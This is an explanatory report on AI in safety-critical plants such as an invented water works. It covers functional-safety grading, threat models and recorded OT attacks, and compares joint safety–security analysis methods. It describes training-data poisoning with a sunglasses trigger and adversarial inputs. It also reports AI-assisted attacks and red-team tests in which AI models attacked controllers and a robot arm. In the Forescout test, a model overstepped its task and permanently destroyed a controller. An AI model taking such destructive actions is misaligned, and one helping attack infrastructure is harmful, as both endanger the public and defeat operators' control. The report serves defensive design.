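# Securing AI in safety-critical systems and using AI to detect cyber-attacks

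## What safety and security mean when a system contains AI

Safety-critical systems are machines and installations whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as vehicles, chemical plants, power grids and water works. Computers have run most of them for decades, and some of those computers now contain artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of models that learned their behaviour from data, for example to recognise road signs or choose a pump's setting. Safety engineering deals mostly with faults and unintentional mistakes, and security engineering with deliberate attempts to make the system malfunction. Learned models make the two harder to separate, because an attacker may be able to cause harm just by giving a model an input it handles badly, even if nothing in the system is broken.

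The running example is an invented water works where a pump injects a treatment chemical into the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the pump. PLCs are industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves or motors. A learned model sets the dose, taking in the flow and quality of the incoming water and sending the PLC a new setting every few minutes. Further down the pipe, a separate sensor measures the concentration of the chemical, and a conventional trip with no learned components stops the pump when the concentration passes a fixed limit. The trip does not protect against too little of the chemical, which is also a hazard. A second learned model, the detector, receives a copy of the plant's measurements and commands and alerts the operators to departures from normal behaviour.

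### Functional safety and how engineers grade it

The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, repeats its definitions. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Good practice prefers inherently safe design to functional safety. If the works stored the chemical so diluted that the pump could not overdose even at full speed, the trip would be unnecessary, and no attacker could undo the protection by computer. Guards and protective devices, which include the trip, come next, and information for users comes last.

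A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop of a machine as its first example. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment poses no unacceptable risk. An action that prevents one hazard can create another. For example, stopping the pump prevents overdosing, but if water keeps flowing to customers, they receive it untreated. A safety instrumented system consists of the sensors, logic and actuators that carry out safety functions separately from normal control. In the water works, these are the downstream sensor, the trip logic and the switch that cuts power to the pump.

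Engineers grade how reliably a safety function must work on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, they use the average probability that it fails when needed. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, gives the probability bands below. Pepperl+Fuchs, another supplier, sets the limit of this "low demand" mode at one demand a year.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures at the upper limit of the band |
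|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

For functions that act often or continuously, the SIL bands instead use dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ at the weak end of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strong end of SIL 4. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below the scale. British inspectors call these functions "sub-SIL", and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers them.

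This example, with assumed numbers, shows how such a probability is calculated. Suppose the trip develops a hidden dangerous failure once in 100 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A failure then goes undetected for about half a year on average, so the trip is out of order 0.5/100, or 0.005, of the time, which is within the SIL 2 band. If the rest of the plant would cause an overdose once every two years without the trip, an overdose gets past the trip about once in 400 years.

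That multiplication is valid only if the overdose and the broken trip are unrelated. This is often a fair assumption when the causes are a pump fault and a worn relay. But an intruder who can reach both the dosing model and the trip can make both happen at once, and the 400-year estimate then no longer applies.

### Random failures, systematic failures and learned models

Safety engineers distinguish a fault (an abnormal condition in a component), an error (a value that differs from the correct one) and a failure (the component stops doing what it should). Random failures occur when hardware wears out or breaks by chance, and the arithmetic above describes them well. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the design or in an operating procedure, and only changing that design or procedure removes them. Engineers concentrated on random failures when safety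 functions were pure hardware, and shifted their attention to systematic ones when software was introduced. Systematic failures are also why, as ABB advises its customers, showing that a function meets its SIL takes far more than the failure calculation. The architecture and the rigour of the development process also count.

A learned model's mistakes are systematic. If a fixed model computes the wrong dose for a certain combination of readings, it will do so every time that combination recurs, and so will a copy of the model on a second computer. Nobody can find the mistake by reading a specification, because the model learned its behaviour from data. The software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) explains that this is because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, free of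 design faults, understandable, predictable and testable.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London, describes it as unlikely that tests alone can demonstrate the levels that the standards require. By a standard statistical rule, claiming with 95% confidence that a function fails less often than once in *N* demands takes about 3*N* realistic demands in a row without a failure. At SIL 3, that means 3,000 demands, or some 30 million hours (3,400 years) for a function that acts continuously. To be realistic, the test demands must occur in the same proportions as the demands in service, but an attacker has no reason to keep to those proportions.

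### What security adds

Security protects three properties of information and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it improperly, and availability means that it works when someone needs it. Confidentiality may matter most in an office network, but the IET puts integrity and availability first for a safety function. At the water works, a stranger who only reads the concentration does not poison anyone by doing so, but the trip needs a true reading (integrity), and the reading, the logic and the switch must all work when an overdose occurs (availability).

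Confidentiality affects safety indirectly, because someone who knows the dosing model's design, training data or known weak spots can work out which inputs will make it go wrong. To handle a loss of availability, designers can make the pump stop when it loses a signal. An attacker who cuts the wire then stops the pump, which prevents an overdose but interrupts treatment. A false reading that looks normal does not trigger this shutdown.

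When a system contains learned components, all three properties extend to things that ordinary software does not have. Integrity now covers the training data, because tampering with it (poisoning) can produce a model that behaves well until a chosen trigger appears. In the IET's example, someone adds sunglasses to the pictures used to train a face-recognition model, so that an intruder wearing sunglasses can enter a hazardous facility. Availability covers computing time, which an attacker can exhaust with requests that need a lot of computation.

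### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's OT and office computers in a stack of layers. The table takes its layers and AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies. The table also shows where each part of the water works is assumed to belong.

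| Level | Contents | Typical use of AI | In the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for models | Flow meter, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | Small trained models, for example for local anomaly detection | PLC that runs the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble | Dosing model, operator screens |
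| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | Detector |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents, analysis of combined plant and office data | Reports and planning |

The trip sits alongside levels 0 and 1 and has its own sensor and logic. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which generate text, at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can generate plausible but false information. The agencies define AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic of some safety instrumented systems, but the difficulties with assurance arise mainly from models that learn.

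The layers describe where a component sits, but data for AI tends to cross them. A model may take readings from level 0, train on a server at level 4 and send its settings back to level 1. Each of these links is a new path that an intruder could use.

### Sorting AI by what it can affect

Two AI components at the same Purdue level can affect safety very differently. TR 5469 therefore classifies AI components along two axes. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, reproduces the classification in full. One axis, the usage level, describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The waterworks examples are again hypothetical.

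| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A learned model trips the pump |
| A2 | Inside it, without automated decisions | A learned diagnostic reports a drifting trip sensor |
| B1 | Only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the trip logic |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for the trip |
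| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The dosing model |
| D | Outside it, with no effect, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | A forecast of the works' electricity bill |

The dosing model belongs at level C because each bad dose is a demand on the trip, and ISO and IEC give a change in the demand rate as their example for this level. The detector's level depends on what its alarms lead to. If an alarm stopped the pump as part of a safety function, the detector would move to A1.

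The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify additional methods, such as further verification, that meet the remaining requirements. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no sufficient methods at the time of publication. A single component can include more than one class. For example, the program libraries a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely Class II or III.

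Together the axes determine what the developer has to do. At levels A1 to C, a Class I component can follow the existing standards, a Class II component must also meet the extra requirements, and a Class III component has no recognised route. At these levels the model must also finish learning before it enters service. At level D the existing standards suffice for every class, and the model may continue learning in operation. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D. That claim depends on segregation, which is itself a security property, so the classification no longer holds if an intruder crosses the boundary.

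### A hydrogen system at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen that leaks into a closed compartment can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. An emergency shutdown system, made of sensors, a conventional logic solver and valves, acts automatically at that limit. It contains no AI and has to meet its safety integrity level (SIL) without relying on the AI. Separately, a group of small neural networks estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings, and a statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Operators see the result and may reduce the flow of hydrogen or turn on ventilation, but the AI cannot operate any equipment itself.

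The results seem to support this division of labour. The designers trained and tested the models on 32 experiments and simulations of hydrogen in a channel 5.8 metres long, not in a ship. The forecasts missed the measured concentration by an average of 1.8 percentage points when given the true leak rate, and by 2.5 when given the system's own estimate. Concentrations ranged up to about 31%, but errors of this size are large relative to the 4% limit for a system that has to decide when to shut down. Flehmig and colleagues write that data-driven models cannot yet reach the failure rates that safety-related systems need.

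They place the AI at level D and present this as their own interpretation of TR 5469, which is open to dispute. The forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown, which reduces demands on the safety system. This is close to the example given for level C, and a note to that level also includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The argument for level D is that no output of the AI can reach the shutdown, so the protection is the same whether the forecast is good, bad or absent. The separation is weaker on the input side because the AI works from copies of the shutdown sensors' readings, so someone who falsifies a reading at the sensor corrupts the input to both the AI and the shutdown.

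### Four kinds of input

How a model behaves under attack depends on the inputs that can reach it, and the IET divides these into four "domain spaces". For the dosing model they look like this:

- The input space is everything that the software can accept. Ten readings of 16 bits each (an assumed design) allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, most of them physically absurd.
- The operational space is what the model should expect in its intended use, including storms, droughts and seasonal change.
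- The failure space is what arrives when something else has broken, such as a flow meter stuck at zero.
- The adversarial space is what arrives when someone is attacking the system.

Developers usually test a model on recorded data from the operational space, with perhaps a few failures included. The measured error rate therefore weights each input by how often it occurs. If the readings that make the dosing model give a dangerous dose occur once in a billion normal samples, a test on a million samples will almost certainly contain none of them, and the model will pass. An attacker, however, looks for such readings and sends them deliberately. An adversarial input can be very close to an ordinary one, as in the IET's example of a road sign that a model misreads because of a few stickers. It can even consist of normal values, as when an attacker replays yesterday's readings in place of today's.

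Tests with broken sensors are useful but limited, because an attacker, unlike a fault, can alter several readings together so that they still agree with one another. In the hydrogen system, an input guard checks for missing values, wrong formats and signals that have gone flat, which are signs of failure that a careful forgery would not show. A separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs might catch some forgeries, but Flehmig and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. Ordinary data cleaning can make matters worse. The IET warns that developers who discard odd-looking records before training may throw out the few examples of attack they had.

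### AI as target and as defence

In the water works, the dosing model is a target because anyone who controls its inputs, training data or settings has some control over the dose. The task is then to keep people safe even when an attacker has made the model wrong. The detector helps defend the works, because a learned model of normal behaviour can pick up combinations of readings and commands that no engineer thought to write a rule for. The IET observes that work on AI and security in safety-related systems has so far concentrated on this use. Much less effort has gone into securing the AI itself.

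The roles overlap in the detector, which also learned from data and which attackers can mislead with crafted inputs. An attacker who wants to overdose the water unnoticed has to get past the trip and will also want to avoid setting off the detector. One who only wants to disrupt the works may prefer to trigger false alarms until the operators start ignoring them.

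## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Nobody can protect a plant against every attacker, so designers write a threat model, which states the attackers they intend to withstand. Four assumptions describe an attacker well enough for design work. Access is what the attacker can already reach or use, such as the road in front of a car's camera, a password for remote maintenance or the plant's own network. Knowledge is what they know about the process and its equipment, skill is what they can do with that knowledge, and aim is what they want to happen. A stranger who finds the water works' PLC on the internet and wants to cause any kind of disruption calls for different protection than someone who has studied the plant and wants to overdose the water unnoticed.

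Planners can check their assumptions about attackers against recorded attacks, because it is easy to assume the kind of attacker that existing defences are built to stop. This check works only if they consider separately how the intruders got in, what they reached, what happened physically and what stopped them.

### Triton, an attack on the protection itself

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia targeted its safety instrumented system. They moved through the plant's networks to the workstation that engineers used to program the Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. From there they loaded their own software, later named Triton, into the controllers. A key switch on the controllers can block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

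These controllers run the same program on redundant processors and check that the copies agree. In August 2017 the intruders' changes made that check fail, and the controllers shut the plant down to its safe state. An earlier shutdown, in June, had looked like an equipment fault. FireEye, a security company that investigated, concluded that the intruders had probably tripped the plant by accident while working towards the ability to cause physical damage, though their exact aim is still an inference. In 2022, US prosecutors published charges over the intrusion against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

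So the attackers' own mistake exposed them, rather than an intrusion alarm. If the changes had worked, the plant would have kept running with protection that might not act when needed. An attacker like this would invalidate the 400-year estimate for the water works.

### The Polish energy sites, 29 December 2025

The best-documented recent case is a set of attacks on Polish energy sites during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson because the intruders destroyed equipment and data and asked for no ransom. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, identifies a second heat and power plant that was attacked.

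| Target | Way in | What the intruders did | Physical effect | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 wind and solar sites | Remote-access devices on the internet that asked only for a password | Disabled controllers and communication equipment at the connection to the grid | Grid companies lost contact and remote control; generation continued | Little on site, since the intruders had enough access to threaten generation as well |
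| Heat and power plant with almost 500,000 customers | The same kind of device, again with no second login step | Stole passwords, then tried to erase data across the company | None reported | Security software halted the erasing program on more than 100 computers where it had started |
| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | A wind farm, then a private mobile network, then a controller with its default password | Stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and the water treatment stopped; customers kept their heat and electricity | Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded backups |

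According to CERT Polska, the national grid would have stayed stable even if all the wind and solar sites had stopped generating. The intruders succeeded there mostly by using default passwords on controllers, operator computers and communication devices. Where an operator computer had a different password, they failed to guess it and left the machine undamaged.

The route into the smaller heat and power plant matters most for a designer. The regional grid company ran a private mobile network to communicate with equipment at its customers' sites. A misconfiguration let any device on this network connect to any other, so the intruders could move from a wind farm to a controller inside the plant that was not exposed to the internet. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, but found that the same configuration was common in Poland. A designer who assumed that attackers had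 no access because the plant was not on the internet would have been wrong.

The intruders began scanning the mobile network on 18 December and spent a week exploring the plant. They connected to three of its PLCs on Christmas Day, probably to prepare for the attack four days later. On 29 December they were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m., so they were still in the network when staff started repairs at about 7:30. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company first blamed them for the stoppage and reported it only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because of what had happened elsewhere that day. The reset that got the PLCs running again also deleted their logs.

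At the larger plant, signs of intrusion go back to March 2025, although investigators could not confirm that the same people were behind the early activity. The attackers searched cloud accounts for emails and files about control systems and the modernisation of OT networks. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker of this kind has read the plant's documents, including any that describe its AI.

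It is disputed who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in them largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had no publicly known history of destructive attacks. The erasing program somewhat resembled tools used by another group, Sandworm, but not enough to settle whether Sandworm took part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* nevertheless attributes the attacks to Sandworm. Western governments link both groups to the Russian state, and which one was responsible makes little difference to a threat model, because the attackers showed the same access and skill either way.

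### Reconnaissance and physical effect in 2026

In August 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The suspects are linked to Iran. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the intruders changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, and some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. The way in was again simple, through PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet.

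On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), about a campaign that had not gone as far. It reports that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet, ran outdated software or had default passwords. Their targets included controller models that carry out safety functions. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation, and reported no physical effect.

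An intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 also stopped short of the physical process. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the intrusion, drawing on an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security company. The intruder used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map networks and pick out a likely route to the control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them.

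Such cases deserve attention even though they are not attacks on the physical process. Brian Proctor, who heads the security company Frenos, told Greig that the Siemens activity is "the first half of an effects operation". The Polish cases support this and indicate how much time can pass between intrusion and physical effects. At the smaller plant, the turbine was stopped 11 days after the first scan of the mobile network. At the larger one, the attempted destruction came about nine months after the first signs of intrusion, if a single group was behind both. Defenders have their best chance to notice an intrusion during this interval.

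### How much skill AI gives an attacker

Threat models have often excluded attacks because they would take rare expertise. Three tests reported in September and October 2026 bear on whether that is still reasonable. Each examined industrial equipment or plans for attacking it. The companies that ran the tests sell security services, so they have an interest in alarming results.

Forescout reported the most cautious result. Its researchers had a working attack on one model of industrial controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. This is difficult because there is no source code to read and little way to see what goes wrong inside the device. Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to steer it out of several dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours of sessions and about $536 in usage fees. Once the attack worked, Claude wrote two variants of it in 12 minutes. It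 then tried to build something more capable and permanently destroyed the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. However, the company used Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models by then.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested newer models on an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robot arm. It gave the models only the boundaries of the network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models met all eight objectives, and in the last they took control of the arm and moved it. One run went from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models paused for human approval before any physical action. They mostly used default passwords and the devices'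 normal commands, as a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run covered work that used to take several specialists days. Some defences did work. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting kept a motor from starting remotely.

Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, of the models Frenos ranked at the frontier, three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts and three others in between 18% and 32%. Among models that anyone can download and run, the best US one succeeded in 5% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36%. Frenos tested only planning, and a plan that looks complete may still fail on real equipment.

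The tests suggest that AI already saves much of the time and expertise needed to exploit ordinary weaknesses. Attacking a controller's internal software still took expert help in September, at least with the model Forescout used. For a system meant to run for 20 years, it seems unwise to rely on either kind of attack staying difficult. It is safer to ask what access an attack requires and assume that someone with that access can acquire the skill to carry it out.

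### How often the AI itself was the target

Investigators have not reported that anyone manipulated a plant's AI components in any of the incidents above. AI appears only as the attackers' tool, in the Siemens scripts, in Monterrey and in a file-destroying script used against a Polish manufacturer on the same day as the energy attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of that script, and notes that it overwrote files more slowly than the simple method it was apparently meant to improve on. The investigators identified only ordinary ways in: exposed devices, default passwords and logins without a second step. Demonstrations of manipulated inputs, such as altered road signs, come from laboratories and test roads.

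A count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because few plants yet have a learned model whose output can hurt someone, so there has been little to attack. Such an attack might also go unrecognised. People at first mistook both Triton and the stopped turbine for ordinary problems, and in Poland much of the evidence was gone before anyone could examine it. If an attacker caused a dosing model to set a slightly wrong dose, the model would look badly tuned.

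An intruder who has the password to a pump's programmable logic controller (PLC) can set the pump directly and doesn't need to deceive the AI model. Deceiving the model becomes worthwhile when a direct command would set off an alarm, or when the model's inputs come from a public place and the attacker needs no password. It therefore makes sense to fix default passwords and exposed devices first, because doing so blocks the known attacks and most routes to the AI. AI-specific protection is needed soonest for vehicles and other machines that use cameras to sense their surroundings.

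### Four attackers to adopt

The profiles below turn this record into assumptions designers can use. The model manipulator profile is an extrapolation because no recorded attack on infrastructure matches it.

| Profile | Access | Knowledge and skill | Aim | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Any device reachable from the internet, using default or stolen passwords | Public manuals and AI-written scripts; little understanding of the process | Any visible disruption | US water utilities, 2026 |
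| Saboteur in the network | The plant's OT for days or months, through remote access or a partner's network | Stolen plant documents; can command and lock controllers and erase logs | An outage that takes long to repair | Poland, 2025 |
| Attacker on the protection | The same, plus the workstation that programs the safety system | Detailed knowledge of the process and of one make of safety controller | Injury or destruction, with the protection disabled | Triton, 2017 |
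| Model manipulator | Some of an AI's inputs, its training data or its settings | Knows the model or has a copy to practise on | A harmful output that raises no alarm | Researchers' tests only |

Every plant with a network connection should plan for the opportunist and the saboteur. It should also plan for the attacker on the protection if people could die when a programmable safety system fails to act, and for the model manipulator if a learned model influences something physical. Nobody has good figures for how often such attackers strike, so possible harm is a better basis for choosing than estimated probability. The profiles can also combine, as when a saboteur who is already in the network starts feeding false readings to a model.

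At the water works, an opportunist who finds the PLC can run the pump at full speed, but the trip stops it. A saboteur can also falsify every reading that crosses the plant network, including those sent to the dosing model and the detector, but the trip still works if its sensor and logic are off that network. If the attacker can reprogram the trip, only measures that no computer can undo still help, such as storing the chemical diluted. The model manipulator may never come near the trip's limit. The trip does not protect against underdosing, so this attacker could make the model underdose the water for days, and the detector would be the only automatic defence.

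## Analysing hazards and attacks together

Knowing who might attack a plant is of little use until someone works out what attackers could make it do and who would get hurt. The plant's hazard studies already contain much of the necessary information, but the engineers who write them often work apart from security specialists. In *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian companies that build control systems, one integrator said that clients train regularly in functional safety and hazard studies but know much less about security. According to the same interviews, owners of gas cogeneration plants consider an attack improbable because attackers have more attractive targets.

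Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, propose keeping the existing safety argument and checking how an attacker would affect each part of it. The hazards mostly stay the same. Too much chemical in the water is equally dangerous whether a worn relay or an intruder caused it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, give a similar example from robotics, in which an attacker's light pulse and a chance reflection can make a laser sensor fail in the same way. But the possibility of an attack changes the judgement of how likely a hazard is to end in an accident. Confidentiality is a partial exception, because Bloomfield and colleagues add a claim that the system does not leak information that would help an attacker, which an ordinary safety analysis has no reason to contain. The idea has since become official advice in Britain, where guidance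 from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), also titled *Security-informed safety*, calls a safety justification "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out security.

### From a hazard to a requirement

The steps below come largely from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the original form of STPA, which does not cover attackers.

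1. List the losses that nobody will accept, such as customers falling ill, and the states of the plant that could lead to them. "The water leaving the works contains too much of the chemical" is a hazard. Inverting it gives a constraint: the concentration must stay below the limit.
2. Draw which controller commands which equipment and what feedback it receives, then go through the commands one by one. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time.
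3. For each unsafe command, look for ways an attacker could bring it about, such as falsifying the feedback, altering the control program or flooding a link so that feedback arrives late. Then look for actions that the same intruder could combine.
4. Rate each result by the severity of the harm, the access the attacker needs, and whether any protection outside the attacker's reach would still prevent the harm.
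5. Write a requirement for each result that matters. It should state what must remain true, in terms that someone can test, and both the safety and the security team must accept it.

The severity rating for an attack should assume that it happens at the worst moment. In April 2025, intruders opened the floodgates of the dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway through an internet-connected control screen with a weak password. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 7.2 million litres of water escaped in four hours before operators regained control. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was well below flood level. Engineers analysing accidental gate openings can reasonably average over high and low water, but an attacker can wait for high water.

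### Ways of dividing the work

The least disruptive arrangement lets both teams keep their own methods and exchange results at agreed points. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an essay on the single Chinese word for both safety and security, describes such a framework by Johnson and Kelly. They consider joint work difficult because the two professions differ in their processes, language and outlook. Eames and Moffett argued in 1999 against merging the analyses completely, because a unified method might hide the conflicts between requirements that it is supposed to resolve.

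Safety teams in process plants usually use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each signal or quantity, and record the causes, consequences and safeguards of each deviation. Frempong-Kore and colleagues did this for a dam's spillway gate and found 18 deviations in five signals and quantities, all with accidental causes. They then re-examined two of them with an attacker in mind. A false low reading of the water level keeps the gate shut while the reservoir rises, and blocked alarms keep the operators from noticing. Both deviations were already in the table, but in separate rows, and a HAZOP has no step for combining rows. The table also listed redundant level sensors as a safeguard, but these do not help if they all report over a network that the attacker controls.

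The same problem appeared in their bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and protective barriers in between. Intrusion detection, checks on incoming values and operator alarms look like separate barriers, but one intruder on a shared network could defeat all three. The teams therefore have to discuss what the safeguards share, such as a network, a password or a piece of software.

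Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) puts accidents and attacks into one table. Analysts list the system's components and their connections, then write down how each component could fail and how someone could misuse it. To identify misuse, they use a checklist of six kinds of attack: impersonation, tampering, denying one's actions, leaking information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. They then estimate how severe the effect is, how exposed the system is and what the attacker is capable of, and combine these estimates into a risk rating.

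In STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security, analysts begin with the losses and the control structure, then consider attacks as possible causes of unsafe commands.

| Approach | What the analysts need | What they produce | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses with an exchange | Signals and design limits; networks, accounts and data | Two sets of findings and a list of links between them | Combined deviations and shared weaknesses, unless the exchange covers them |
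| FMVEA | Components and their connections | One table of failures and attacks, with risk ratings | Hazards that arise between components |
| STPA-Sec | Unacceptable losses, control structure, network layout | Unsafe commands and the scenarios behind them, without a ranking | Threats to data that plays no direct part in control |

### What trials have found

There is little evidence for preferring one method over another. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method*, which tested two newer methods on a conceptual autonomous ship, notes that only a few studies have compared joint methods in practice.

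Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, applied three methods to a three-metre model of a cargo ship. With FMVEA they found mostly failures of single components and attacks on them, such as a lost or jammed radio link. With STPA and STPA-Sec they also found hazards from interactions between parties, for example an operator setting a route while the dock was refusing departures because other ships were leaving. With CHASSIS, which describes ways of misusing the system as short scenarios, they found steps taken in the wrong order, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety and security checks. Its results depend more on who does the analysis than those of the other methods. They spent 30 hours just drawing the control structure for STPA, and 27 hours on the central FMVEA table.

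The comparison may be biased towards STPA and CHASSIS. The team used FMVEA first and concentrated it on the boat's main computer, so they knew the boat better by the time they tried the others.

*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) is a follow-up study of the same boat that looked for threats STPA-Sec had missed. Drawing how data moves between the components revealed five more, most of them unencrypted links. Misuse scenarios added two and attack trees added one. When the researchers analysed security before safety, they identified further links whose compromise could lead to an unsafe command, and they recommend analysing security both before and after safety. However, their second attempt also used a more detailed data diagram, so it is unclear whether the diagram or the change in order made the difference.

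*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a comparison by Wei and Madnick, who found more hazards in a car's over-the-air updates with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students in Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements. STPA was more effective than failure tables and fault trees, but also slower. The experiment did not cover attacks. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations of STPA-Sec that emerged when engineers applied it to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system.

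Torkildson and colleagues considered none of their three methods sufficient for systems that learn, and called for continuous verification alongside the learning. They expected STPA and CHASSIS to cope better than FMVEA, because analysts can study how a system operates without knowing how it works inside. For example, an excessive dose is unsafe regardless of how the dosing model calculated it. On this evidence, it is sensible to find hazards with STPA-Sec, add a data-flow diagram for the links that method overlooks, and use an FMVEA table if the company needs a ranking. A plant with a good HAZOP can extend that instead, as long as somebody checks for problems that involve more than one row.

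### Why an attacker breaks the usual arithmetic

An estimate like the 400 years for the water works can be far from the truth when one attacker can reach both the process and its protection. As a second example, again with assumed numbers, suppose ordinary faults cause 0.1 dangerous demands a year and the protection fails on 0.005 of them. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.01 chance that an attacker both causes a dangerous demand and disables the protection.

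| Situation | Accidents a year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Faults only | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Faults, plus the attacker | 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105 | 95 years |
| The same, with protection that is twice as reliable | 0.00025 + 0.01 = 0.01025 | 98 years |
| Faults, plus an attacker who can cause the demand but cannot reach the protection | 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00055 | 1,800 years |

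The attacker makes accidents 21 times as frequent. The 0.01 is added in full because the trip offers no protection once someone has disabled it, however reliable it was before. Making the trip twice as reliable, for instance by testing it twice as often, reduces the total accident frequency by only about 2%, while putting it out of the attacker's reach removes almost all of the added risk. Even the last line of the table is slightly optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker strikes at a random moment. Someone who has read the maintenance schedule might choose a day when staff have bypassed the trip for a test.

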